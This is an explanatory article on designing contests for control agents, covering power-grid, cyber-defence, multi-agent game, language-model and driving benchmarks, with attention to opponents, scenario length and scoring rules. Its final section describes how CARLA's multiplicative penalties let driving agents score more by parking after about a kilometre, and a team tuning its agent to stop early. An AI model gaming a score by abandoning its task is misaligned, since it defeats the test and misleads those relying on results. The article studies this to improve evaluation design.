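Training against the contest's type of attacker more than doubled survival against that attacker but didn't help against the adaptive one. Only training against the adaptive attacker helped in every test. This is better evidence that practice against attacks improves robustness, and also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the attacker. Attacks came almost six times as often as in the contest, so the survival times are a poor guide to how long these agents would have lasted there.

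### Preparing for an attack and recovering from one

An agent can survive an attack because it arranged the grid safely beforehand or because it reacted well afterwards. A contest score doesn't distinguish between the two, so Omnes and colleagues measured preparation separately. They ran the agents through the 24 test scenarios without the opponent, and at every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether another line would overload before the agent could respond.

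They scored each of the ten lines 1 if its loss is harmless and 0 if it causes an overload. They then sorted the results from worst to best and weighted them by wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/9), where j is the position in that order, choosing λ so that the worst 20% of the lines carry 95% of the weight. A single dangerous line therefore lowers an agent's score by about 78% of the maximum.

Baidu's agent was clearly the best prepared in almost all the scenarios. The agents from Huawei and lujixiang were only about as well prepared as the simple baseline, despite their much higher contest scores. Omnes and colleagues think these two mostly repaired the damage after an attack. That may be good enough for the contest, but an operator who wants the grid to be safe before an attack would prefer Baidu's agent by more than the scores suggest. The winner of the 2023 contest built one set of actions for responding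 to attacks and another for preparing for them.

Even the best agent's robustness was uneven. In the unfinished scenario, set in December, only Baidu's agent survived the loss of a very high-voltage line, but it then failed after an attack that a human could probably have handled. During the first attack, consumption kept rising until ten in the morning, and the agent handled the new overloads with changes at seven substations, sometimes in sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues describe some of these sequences as superhuman.

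Surviving one severe attack did not guarantee that the agent would survive the next. The organisers concluded that such an agent would be better assisting an operator than running the grid alone.

The other agents never faced the later attack in that scenario because they had already failed. To see how all agents handle that attack, organisers would have to start a separate scenario shortly before it, with the same grid layout for everyone.

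### Learning an opponent's habits

An agent that does well against a scripted opponent may have learned that opponent's habits instead of a general defence. The cyber-defence contest CAGE 2, for example, used scripted attackers. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that starts on one computer and tries to reach an important server. Besides an inactive attacker, the contest had two scripts. "B-line" starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route, while "Meander" explores the network and tries to take over every machine in one part before moving on to the next.

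Entrants knew these scripts and could train against them. Most of the best agents had a separate defender for each attacker and a selector that identified which attacker was present. This is a sensible way to win the contest, but the selector would have no suitable defender for a third kind of attacker.

The mix of attackers also affected the ranking. These are approximate mean scores for the top two agents in the longest episodes, where 0 is the best possible score:

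| Agent | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| CardiffUniv, first place | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Apple, second place | −11.4 | −19.4 |

CardiffUniv's agent has the better average when both attackers are equally common. If B-line had made up more than about 54% of these episodes, Apple's agent would have had the better average.

*Beyond CAGE*, by Apple's Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), reports further signs that the B-line attacker was predictable. For comparison, the team trained a defender that knew which attacker it faced and received no false or missing alarms. Apple's best agent had neither advantage but still did better against B-line, scoring −11.5 to the comparison defender's −14.9 in the longest episodes. Wolk and colleagues think perfect information adds little because B-line follows a fixed path. The comparison defender's mostly default training settings may also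 explain part of the difference.

They had tried to avoid this kind of overfitting by switching between B-line and Meander during training. Their agents still did worse overall against a new attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than B-line or Meander. The agents had therefore probably learned defences that were too specific to those two.

### Other entrants as opponents

The 2022 Neural MMO contest avoided the problem of a single script by having entrants' agents play against each other in a simulated game world, where they searched for food and water and could fight. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each match had 16 teams of eight agents on a map of 128 by 128 tiles and lasted 1,024 steps. Every entrant submitted one program to control a whole team, and the maps and starting positions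 changed from match to match.

Teams had four tasks: exploring, improving their foraging skills, finding equipment and defeating other players. Each task was worth 4, 10 or 21 points, depending on the highest level that any team member reached, so the maximum was 84.

Entrants first played against the organisers' teams, which became stronger over three stages. The first stage used simple scripts whose code was public. The second used agents that had learned to act individually, and the third used agents that had learned to act as a team. Results came back within about ten minutes. Entrants who scored at least 25 points in the first stage could also join weekly tournaments against other entrants, whose agents they had not met in training.

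The organisers received 1,679 submissions. Forty-eight teams passed the first stage, 16 qualified for the third, and six were clearly better than the organisers' best team. Some entrants who ranked high in the first or second stage fell behind in the tournaments. Chen and colleagues see this as overfitting to the built-in opponents.

Another explanation is that the other entrants were stronger. The leading teams' results in the third stage were similar to those in the last tournament, although the third stage also used fixed, built-in opponents. For the best teams, results against a strong fixed opponent seem to have predicted tournament results fairly well. Testing against a fixed opponent also took fewer resources than running a tournament.

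The organisers ranked the tournament entrants with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's strength from its match results and the strength of its opponents. Mean scores would have been a poor basis for the ranking, because one team may face weaker opponents than another, and a good mean can hide bad results against strong opponents. In the final evaluation, each submission played about 1,000 matches against randomly chosen entrants.

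The ranking still depended on who entered. Suppose team A usually beats team B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A's rating will be high if many entrants play like B and low if many play like C. More matches make the rating more precise for that group of entrants, but they don't show how A would do against a different group.

### Withholding and varying opponents

If a contest has built-in opponents, its organisers can keep one secret until the final test. Entrants can train against the public opponents but can't write a defence tailored to the secret one. They still need to know what kinds of attack are possible, because otherwise the final test may depend on skills that they were never told they needed.

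Varying a known opponent takes less work. In the power-grid contest, organisers could change which lines it attacks, how often it attacks and how long each attack lasts. Grid2Op now includes an opponent that combines several attackers, each in a different area of the grid. Organisers would have to check that the scenarios remain solvable, since two attacks at once may leave no route for the power.

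After the Neural MMO contest, Chen and colleagues released 20 of the submitted agents as test opponents. They include aggressive and cautious strategies, some learned and some hand-written, so a new agent has to cope with more than one style. Researchers can compare agents against the same 20 opponents, which they couldn't do if the entrants kept changing. But anyone can now train against them, so they can no longer serve as unseen opponents.

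A secret opponent can reveal overfitting even if it is weaker than the public ones. Against a stronger opponent, an agent may do worse simply because the test is harder. Wolk and colleagues' weaker attacker avoids this problem, so organisers could include a similar one in the final test and report its results separately.

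## Choosing how long scenarios last

Longer scenarios expose an agent to more attacks and give early mistakes more time to cause trouble. An opponent that can attack once a day, for example, gets one chance in a one-day scenario and seven in a week-long one. The 2019 power-grid competition mixed scenarios of one day (288 steps) and three days (864 steps) because its organisers expected short ones to favour greedy agents and long ones to favour stable agents.

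### How survival falls with length

Suppose that an agent has the same probability h of a game over at every step. It survives one step with probability 1 − h, two steps with probability (1 − h)², and a scenario of T steps with probability:

S(T) = (1 − h)ᵀ

Doubling the length squares the chance of survival. An agent that completes 90% of one-day scenarios would complete 81% of two-day ones.

Take two invented agents that score zero after a game over. The greedy agent earns 1.1 points for each scenario it completes, because it always picks the action that frees the most capacity, but its failure rate is 0.0004 per step. The stable agent earns only 1 point and has a failure rate of 0.0001. The expected score is the number of points times the chance of survival:

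| Length | Greedy agent survives | Greedy agent's expected score | Stable agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (288 steps) | 89.1% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Three days (864 steps) | 70.8% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Four weeks (8,064 steps) | 4.0% | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The greedy agent wins narrowly over one day and loses clearly over three. The two agents tie at about 318 steps, or 26.5 hours, so a contest with one-day scenarios would have a different winner from one with two-day scenarios.

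Mixing scenario lengths doesn't give both types of agent an equal chance. The greedy agent gains only 0.009 points in a one-day scenario but loses 0.139 in a three-day one, so a single three-day scenario among ten puts the stable agent ahead on average. The 2019 scoring favoured long scenarios even more, because it added up spare capacity over every step, so a completed three-day scenario counted roughly three times as much as a one-day scenario.

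*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to AI agents doing software and research tasks, measuring a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. A constant failure rate fitted the results about as well as a more complicated curve. An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. In the invented example, the half-life is about six days for the greedy agent and 24 days for the stable one.

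A half-life can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. By Ord's formula, an agent completes 99% of its tasks only if they are about a seventieth as long as its half-life. For the stable agent, that task length is about 100 steps, or a little over eight hours.

### When the failure rate changes

On a real grid the risk differs from step to step. If hₜ is the probability of failure at step t, the chance of surviving the whole scenario is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T), so making a scenario longer adds very little risk if hₜ is small in the added steps. Marot and colleagues counted overloads for the 2019 contest and found none between two and five in the morning, and almost four times as many on Wednesdays as on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays together. A one-day scenario on a Wednesday may therefore be harder than a three-day scenario that starts on a Friday.

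The agent's own behaviour can also change the failure rate:

- **Drift** raises it. An agent that keeps rearranging the grid without ever restoring the standard layout may end up in layouts with fewer safe options.
- **Delayed consequences** postpone failures. If a bad decision causes a blackout 300 steps later, an agent that makes it on the first step still completes every 288-step scenario.
- **Recovery** lowers it again after a crisis. An agent that returns to a safe layout every night starts each day afresh, so its tenth day may be no riskier than its first.

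Ord suggests that recovery is one reason people did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

But Ord also points out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each had a constant failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios has this effect too. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each day in easy scenarios and a 60% chance in hard ones, with equal numbers of both. It completes 79.5% of the one-day scenarios. If its chance of surviving each day were always 79.5%, it would complete 50% of the three-day scenarios. It actually completes 59%, because most of the scenarios that reach the third day are easy. Its failure rate seems to fall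 over time, although it is constant within each scenario.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a stronger version of this point. For the kinds of curve that researchers usually fit, no amount of data on success against task length can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Telling the explanations apart requires other measurements, such as whether an agent is still on course at a fixed step.

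Zhao made such a measurement with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The model worked through 100 chains of simple calculations in which each result depends on the one before. It did each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. Making the task longer also made its beginning harder, since the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued.

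The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the model's instructions. A power-grid agent doesn't have this problem, since an observation at noon on the first day is the same size whether the scenario lasts one day or three. If organisers also don't tell agents how long a scenario will last, they can get both the one-day and three-day results from a single three-day run by noting each agent's score after 288 steps, at the end of the first day.

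### The 2019 agents over a whole month

Marot and colleagues ran three leading agents from the 2019 contest on a batch of month-long training scenarios. The winning agent, by Lan and colleagues, failed 5 times, LearningRL 11 times and Smart Dispatcher 9 times. In the contest itself, the winner and LearningRL had completed all ten test scenarios, and Smart Dispatcher had failed one.

Marot and colleagues don't give the size of the batch, so the failure rates are unknown. They used 50 month-long scenarios to count overloads. If the batch was the same, the agents failed in 10%, 22% and 18% of the scenarios.

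The contest's ten scenarios lasted between 10 and 30 days in total, at most about as long as a single month-long scenario. If they lasted 20 days, and the failure rates above were constant and applied to them, the winning agent would have had a 93% chance of completing all ten, Smart Dispatcher 87% and LearningRL 84%. The real chances were probably lower, because the organisers chose difficult days. Even so, completing all ten was only weak evidence of robustness, and Smart Dispatcher's one failure was only weak evidence that it was less robust than LearningRL.

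Marot and colleagues see the failures in month-long scenarios as signs of "instabilities on the long term". The failures alone don't prove this, since an agent with a low, constant failure rate is also more likely to fail over a month than over a day. At a constant rate, a 10% chance of failure per month corresponds to less than 0.4% per day.

The agents' behaviour doesn't clearly support the idea either. The organisers noticed that the winning agent kept drifting away from the standard layout, and thought this might harm it in long scenarios. LearningRL's agent, which changed only two substations, could return to that layout. Yet the winning agent failed least often and LearningRL's most often. Drift may still have caused some of the failures, but it wasn't the main difference between the agents.

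Organisers could test for drift by restarting the simulator from the morning of the day an agent failed, with the standard layout but the same demand and weather. If the agent gets through the day, the layout it had built up probably caused the failure. If it fails again, the day was too hard for it, and a one-day scenario would have shown the same weakness.

Researchers have since moved to longer tests. The 2020 power-grid contest used week-long scenarios. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tested agents on a similar 14-substation grid for up to 6,048 steps (three weeks) in each of 100 scenarios.

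### Three lengths in a cyber-defence contest

According to Kiely and colleagues, the cyber-defence contest CAGE 2 tested each defender in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. At each length, the defender faced two active attackers, B-line and Meander, and an inactive one called Sleep. Each of the nine combinations of length and attacker ran for 1,000 episodes.

A defender starts with zero points and can only lose them. At each step, it loses 0.1 points for every ordinary computer the attacker fully controls, except the one where the attacker starts, and 1 point for every server the attacker fully controls. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a computer to a clean state and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the most important server.

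Almost all the defenders got a perfect zero against Sleep at every length, so those three combinations had almost no effect on the ranking. The table gives the approximate mean scores of six of the 17 defenders against the other two attackers. Agent 1 is CardiffUniv's, which won, and agent 2 is Apple's:

| Agent | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 |
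|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −13.8 | −5.6 | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −5.9 | −11.4 | −6.5 | −10.3 | −19.4 |
| 10 | −4.8 | −8.1 | −17.2 | −8.0 | −12.9 | −22.9 |
| 11 | −4.4 | −7.7 | −15.7 | −6.6 | −11.8 | −29.5 |
| 12 | −6.0 | −10.2 | −22.1 | −6.2 | −11.7 | −25.5 |
| 14 | −4.6 | −8.5 | −17.4 | −9.2 | −22.3 | −57.7 |

Against Meander, agents 2 and 11 are practically tied at 30 steps, but agent 2 is ten points ahead at 100 steps. Agent 12 beats agent 2 at 30 steps but finishes six points behind it at 100. A contest with only 30-step episodes would have missed most of agent 2's lead over agent 11 and placed agent 12 ahead of agent 2.

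An episode of 100 steps is 3.3 times as long as one of 30, so a defender that lost points at a steady rate would lose 3.3 times as many. Losses grew by more than that for 14 of the 17 defenders against B-line, but for only 8 against Meander. Agent 14's losses against Meander grew the most, by a factor of 6.3.

The differences between the columns show roughly when defenders lose points, assuming they start every episode the same way whatever its length. Against Meander, agent 14 lost about 0.31 points per step in the first 30 steps, 0.66 in the next 20 and 0.71 in the last 50. Agent 1 lost 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16 over the same periods. Agent 1 seems to have kept the attacker under control, while agent 14 did not. Meander works through the network methodically, so a 30-step episode often ends before a weak defence starts losing points quickly.

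Episode length also affects what the defenders do. In short episodes, CardiffUniv's agent used proportionally more decoys, which waste the attacker's time, and in longer ones it relied more on finding and removing the attacker. Kiely and colleagues think the best strategy may change as an episode goes on. A simpler possibility is that the agent sets up its decoys first, in which case short episodes mostly test how well it prepares.

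No defender was best in every combination of attacker and scenario length. CardiffUniv's agent was best against Meander at all three lengths. Apple's was best against B-line at 50 and 100 steps, and the two agents tied at 30.

### How a plain average favours long episodes

The first CAGE contest had the same nine combinations, and the final score was the average of an agent's scores on them, with equal weight for each (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*). But an agent can lose more points in 100 steps than in 30, so long episodes have more influence on the result. If losses are proportional to length, the 100-step episodes account for 56% of an agent's total loss, the 50-step episodes for 28% and the 30-step episodes for 17%. For the winning agent, by Foley and colleagues, about a third of the total loss came from one combination,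 the 100-step episodes against B-line.

Episode length can affect the gaps between agents even more. In CAGE 2, the sum of agent 2's mean scores is 18.8 points higher than agent 11's, and 77% of that lead comes from the 100-step episodes.

The ranking of agents 10 and 11 depends on how scores from scenarios of different lengths are combined. Agent 11's total is better than agent 10's by 1.8 points at 30 steps and 1.6 points at 50 steps, but worse by 5.1 points at 100 steps, so agent 10 ranks higher overall. If the organisers divided each score by the number of steps before averaging, agent 11 would rank higher.

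Neither method is always right. If real attacks last a long time, long episodes should count for more. But organisers who want that should choose the weights deliberately, because otherwise the weights depend on which lengths they happened to pick.

### Longer or harder

A scenario is longer if it has more steps and harder if each step is more likely to go wrong, so a longer scenario isn't necessarily harder. In most tests the two increase together, and a low score on the long tasks could have either cause. For example, in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark for language-model agents, telecom tasks take 59.6 steps on average and retail tasks take 26.6. The three models tested succeeded at 34% to 49% of the telecom tasks and 74% to 79% of the retail tasks. These results don't show whether the success rates were lower on telecom tasks because those tasks are longer or for some other reason.

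Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, who report these figures, built a benchmark that controls length and difficulty separately. The agent gets a partly completed timetable with 35 slots, for example a week of university courses, and has to fill the empty ones. Each empty slot has 25 candidates, and only one of them is correct. The wrong candidates come in two forms:

- Some break a rule for the slot itself, such as a maximum price for the course. The agent can rule these out without looking at the rest of the timetable.
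- Others, called decoys, fit the slot but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price.

Yang and colleagues set the length of a scenario by the number of empty slots in a timetable, from 1 to 21, and its difficulty by the number of decoys, from 0 to 25. They used six slot counts and nine decoy counts, which gives 54 combinations. They made one timetable for each combination in each of six subjects, such as courses, travel and meals, for a total of 324.

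Tests of three models varied the number of empty slots and the number of decoys separately. With no decoys, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of empty slots. With 15 empty slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. The results for all combinations show whether a model is limited by the number of slots or by the number of decoys. A single average would hide the difference between a model that could manage 21 slots without decoys but not five slots with many, and a model that could do the opposite.

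The separation isn't perfect, because all the slots share the same overall rules. Each choice limits the later ones, so a timetable with 21 empty slots also needs more complicated reasoning than one with a single empty slot. Each combination has only six timetables, so one extra failure lowers its score by 17 percentage points, which makes broad trends more reliable than the score for any single combination.

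Organisers of control contests could use a similar design. A power-grid contest might run one-, three- and seven-day scenarios, each with line limits at three levels. If an agent's daily failure rate stays constant as scenarios get longer, its total failures rise only because it faces more days. If the rate goes up even though the days are equally demanding, something is building up over time.

Shortening a scenario can also make success harder. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. Only three of the 16 models ever finished with more cash than they started with. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested did. They conclude that the models are weak at short-term goals too. But spending on research or advertising costs money immediately and may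 pay off only weeks later, so 50 days may be too short for a good strategy to make a profit.

Changing the difficulty had a clearer effect. With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept the 500 days but weakened the competitor that raises customers' expectations. The task generally became easier, and much easier when they removed the competitor.

### One long run with milestones

The speedrunning track of the 2025 PokéAgent contest used a much longer scenario, a single task that requires thousands of decisions. An agent had to play the role-playing game *Pokémon Emerald* up to its first major battle, against a character called Roxanne. The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones and ranked agents by the share they reached, then by how long they took. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

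Milestones let a competition rank agents that fail before the end of a long scenario, as many do. Only 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all 15 milestones, so the other 16 would have tied under pass-or-fail scoring. Developers can also see where their agent got stuck, which is more useful than knowing only that it failed.

When several agents finish a scenario, their times can show differences that a completion score can't. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, about half the average human player's time but more than twice the best human speedrunner's. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three models reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, but one needed about 160,000 game frames and another about 477,000.

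Whether a contest measures length in time or in actions can also affect the ranking. In the PokéAgent contest, the game kept running while an agent was thinking, so slow decisions used up time. Heatz won with 1,608 actions, while the team Deepest needed only 649 but came fifth because its agent took longer over each action.

The long run also showed how much agents depend on their harness, the software that gives a language model the tools and memory it needs to play the game. Karten and colleagues tried general harnesses designed for programming as well as their own, which they had designed for the game. With the general ones, agents often misjudged their progress and lost track of their plan over thousands of decisions. The same models did much better with the specialised harness. A test lasting a few dozen steps might not have shown these problems, because all the relevant information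 could have fit in the model's input.

One long run is still only one scenario. Every team in the PokéAgent Challenge faced the same route and knew it in advance, so agents could specialise in it. The two fastest agents had learned by trial and error, which suits a single known route. The rules asked teams to submit logs and a video of their run, so a result may also be the best of several attempts. The contest therefore tested whether an agent could keep going for thousands of steps, but not whether it could do so in a game it hadn't prepared for.

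### What long episodes cost

Long episodes use more computing time, which can exclude some methods. In CAGE 2, each defender had to make 540,000 decisions for the full evaluation, which would take more than six days at one second per decision. The only entry that used no neural network searched through possible sequences of actions. It was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes per combination, and they left it out of the main results.

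A fixed time limit makes this problem worse. In 2019, an agent had 20 minutes to finish a scenario, ten times as long as the do-nothing agent needed. If the limit was the same for every length, an agent had 4.2 seconds per step in a one-day scenario but 1.4 in a three-day one. An agent that simulates many actions before choosing would do worse in long scenarios for reasons unrelated to stability. Organisers can avoid this by setting the limit per step.

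With language models, longer scenarios often cost more money. In CEO-BENCH, the best run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost $348, and the researchers ran each model only three times. Results varied greatly between runs with the same settings. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Karten and colleagues ended their route at the first major battle partly to keep costs reasonable. Even on that short part of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between six and a half and almost 21 hours.

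Evaluation time depends on the test environment as well as the agent. Yang and colleagues estimate that 41% of the evaluation time on τ²-bench goes to the environment, in which a second language model plays the customer. Their own benchmark looks up every answer in a stored file, so long tasks take less time to run. A power grid simulator can't do this because it has to recalculate the flows after every action.

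Longer scenarios leave fewer independent tests, which makes the results less certain. Organisers with enough computing time to simulate 84 days can run 84 one-day scenarios, 28 three-day scenarios or three four-week scenarios. Three scenarios give only three starting points, and the days within each share a season and are affected by the agent's earlier actions. If an agent's failure ends a four-week scenario on the second day, the agent isn't tested on the remaining 26 days. Long routes in driving contests have the same problem.

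But fewer, longer episodes are sometimes the better use of a budget. In CAGE 2, 1,000 episodes of 30 steps couldn't separate agents 2 and 11 against Meander. For the same number of steps, the organisers could have run 300 episodes of 100 steps, which would have separated the agents easily. The margins of error would have been about 0.6 points for agent 2 and 2.2 for agent 11, almost twice as wide as with 1,000 episodes of that length, but the gap between the agents at that length was ten points.

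The best length therefore depends on how long bad decisions take to have consequences. If nearly all consequences appear within a day, one-day scenarios give the most independent tests for a given budget, but however many are run, they will miss consequences that take a week. Organisers can check for slower consequences before the contest by running a few baseline agents for a long time and comparing their failure rates on similar days early and late in the run. If the rates are about the same, they can spend most of the budget on short scenarios and keep a few long ones as a check.

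Organizers can also save the state of the grid partway through an agent's long run and start several short scenarios from there, each with different weather and demand. This tests how the agent copes with the situation it has created, without repeating the weeks that led up to it.

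## Turning scenario results into a ranking

A contest's scoring rule can undermine its organisers' reasons for choosing the scenarios. For example, the leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA uses routes of about ten kilometres, which are long enough to show whether an agent can keep driving safely. Until March 2025, however, the leading agents could score more points by parking after a kilometre or two, which made most of each route useless as a test.

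Organisers score each agent on each scenario, then combine the scores into a ranking. The scoring of individual scenarios caused the trouble in CARLA and the early power-grid contests, but how organisers combine the scores can also change who wins.

### Spare capacity, or nothing

In the 2019 power-grid contest, an agent scored 1 − r² points at each step for a line carrying a share r of its limit, and none for an overloaded line. The grid had 20 lines, so an agent could score at most 20 points per step, or 5,760 per day. Lowering a line's load from 90% to 80% of its limit added 0.17 points, while lowering it from 30% to 20% added only 0.05. Marot and colleagues chose this curve because the busiest lines limit how much more power the grid can carry.

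An agent lost its points for any step in which it took an illegal action. It lost all its points for the scenario if it reached a game over, so a blackout in the last five minutes of a three-day scenario resulted in a score of zero, the same as a blackout in the first hour.

Only three agents completed all ten test scenarios: Lan and colleagues' winning entry, Lebron James; its sister entry, Stephan Curry; and LearningRL. A single failure was enough to rule out Kamikaze, Smart Dispatcher and Menardpr. If the scenarios are equally long, one game over reduces the total score by about 10%, and better use of the grid could hardly make up for that. For example, raising the winning agent's warning level had improved its mean score by less than 6%.

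Entrants therefore concentrated on survival. Most agents took few actions over a scenario, which Marot and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the agents avoided overloads and otherwise left the grid alone. This made the easy scenarios in particular less useful for ranking agents, because almost any agent survives when nothing overloads, and survivors can be compared only on efficiency.

The score was also a poor guide for training. A line scores zero whether it is at 110% or 150% of its limit, so an agent gets no credit for partly reducing an overload. LearningRL's team instead trained its agent with a reward that penalised overloads heavily.

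### A benchmark computed with hindsight

To find out how much efficiency the entrants had left unused, Marot and colleagues computed an oracle for the test scenarios. They did this in five steps:

1. They picked 13 useful settings at five substations, and four lines that could be on or off.
2. They combined these into layouts of the whole grid. Together with each substation's standard setting, they allow up to 8,640 combinations.
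3. They ran thousands of layouts through each scenario, keeping each one fixed from start to finish, and recorded the points it earned at every step.
4. They linked each layout at one step to all the layouts that the rules let an agent reach by the next step.
5. They searched these links for the path with the most points, known as the longest path.

The method works because agents can't influence supply or demand. The flows at noon depend only on the noon layout and on who is producing and consuming, so a few thousand runs are enough to score an enormous number of sequences. The search is also quick. It works backwards from the end, finding the best total from each layout by adding its current points to the best total among the layouts reachable next.

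In an invented example with three layouts, A, B and C, the agent starts in A and can switch between A and B or between B and C, but not directly between A and C.

| Layout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 17 | 16 |

A greedy agent stays in A for the second step, moves to B for the third and reaches C for the fourth, ending with 60 points. The oracle moves to B one step earlier. It scores two points less on that step but reaches C for the third, and ends with 62.

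The oracle beat every agent in the contest, but it isn't a strict upper limit, since a layout that the organisers left out might do better still. They used it to rescale the scores:

rescaled score = 100 × (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

An agent that does no better than the do-nothing agent gets 0, and one that matches the oracle gets 100. For this purpose, the organisers switched off game overs for the do-nothing agent, so that its score reflected efficiency alone. They published the results of two agents:

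| Scenario | Lebron James | Smart Dispatcher | Lebron James's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 72.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | 90.2 | −10.5 | 100.7 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 49.5 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 47.0 | 48.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 43.5 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 39.5 | 38.0 |
| 9 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| **Mean** | 72.3 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| **Worst** | 47.0 | −10.5 | 57.5 |
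| **Scenarios won** | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Lebron James wins on all three measures. The table seems to leave out the penalty for a game over. Smart Dispatcher failed on one of the ten scenarios, and a score of zero there would probably have been below −300 on this scale, because the do-nothing agent already earns most of the available points.

Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents did not optimise the grid well. That seems a little harsh on the winner, which closed almost three quarters of the gap between doing nothing and the oracle. Smart Dispatcher acted far more often but closed less than half of the gap, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how efficient an agent is.

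Unlike the original score, the rescaled score gives a one-day scenario the same weight as a three-day one. But rescaling can magnify trivial differences. If the do-nothing agent scores 4,500 points and the oracle 4,550, an agent with 4,525 gets a rescaled score of 50. If the two reference scores are 4,000 and 4,800, the same gain of 25 points adds only about 3 to the rescaled score.

### Partial credit in 2020

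The 2020 contest replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a scale that had four fixed points:

- −100 for an immediate blackout
- 0 for doing as well as the do-nothing agent
- 80 for completing the week
- 100 for completing it and also cutting operating costs as far as the scale rewarded

An agent's final score was its mean over 24 scenarios. The partial credit for late failures affected the top scores. In nine of the 24 robustness-track scenarios, no agent completed the week, and no agent earned more than 80 points in any scenario, so completed weeks could add at most 50 points to an agent's mean. Baidu's agent, which won with 59.26, therefore earned at least nine of its points from weeks it did not finish.

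Marot and colleagues reserved the last 20 points for reducing the cost of energy losses, and nobody earned any of them. They wonder how hard the task is and how large the incentive should be. The incentive seems to have been too small. A perfect result on costs in one scenario raised an agent's mean by 0.8 points, while completing a week that it used to fail halfway might raise it by about twice as much. Baidu's team trained its agent with survival time as the only reward. The two aims also partly conflicted, because changing the output of power plants could help an agent survive but cost money.

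The scale also changed slope at zero, the do-nothing agent's score. If that agent lasts only 25 of the 2,016 steps in a week and the score rises linearly between the fixed points, each step is worth 4 points below zero but only 0.04 above it. Failing five steps earlier than the do-nothing agent then gives a score of −20, while failing five steps later gives 0.2. Marot and colleagues saw agents lose up to 20 points over a few steps in this way, and suggest softening the scale for agents that do only slightly worse than the do-nothing agent.

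This penalises agents for trying to prevent a blackout. If an attempt fails and brings the blackout forward by 25 minutes, the agent can lose as many points as the full reward for efficiency.

### When parking beats driving

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route an agent completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision the agent had with a pedestrian multiplied the factor by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and each red light it ran by 0.7. The agent's final score is the mean of its driving scores over all routes.

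Because the penalties multiply, continuing to drive can lower the score. An agent that has hit one vehicle by the halfway point has 50 × 0.6 = 30 points. If it hits two more in the second half, it finishes with 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6 points, less than if it had stopped halfway.

Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, works out the best moment to stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed and I the average penalty factor per kilometre. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score is:

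D(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

Its derivative is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I), which is zero at:

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

Stopping early improves the score if this value is below 1, which means I < e^(−1/L). The official test routes average 10.295 km, so the threshold is e^(−0.0971) = 0.907, which matches the published figure. If vehicle collisions are the only infractions, an agent falls below the threshold once it averages about two per route.

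The best stopping distance in kilometres is −1 / ln I, whatever the length of the route. Zimmerlin estimated I at 0.43 for the TransFuser++ (TF++) agent, which gives 1.18 km. The team chose 1.5 km for the contest because the test town seemed to cause fewer infractions than the validation town. At that distance the car stopped, and the simulator ended the route after three minutes without movement.

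Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested the trick on 20 validation routes with an average length of 12.39 km. These are their results together with those of an earlier test in Zimmerlin's thesis:

| Test of TF++ | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | No | 70.1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
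| Thesis | Yes | 8.0% | 0.59 | 4.81 |
| Trained on all towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out of training | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
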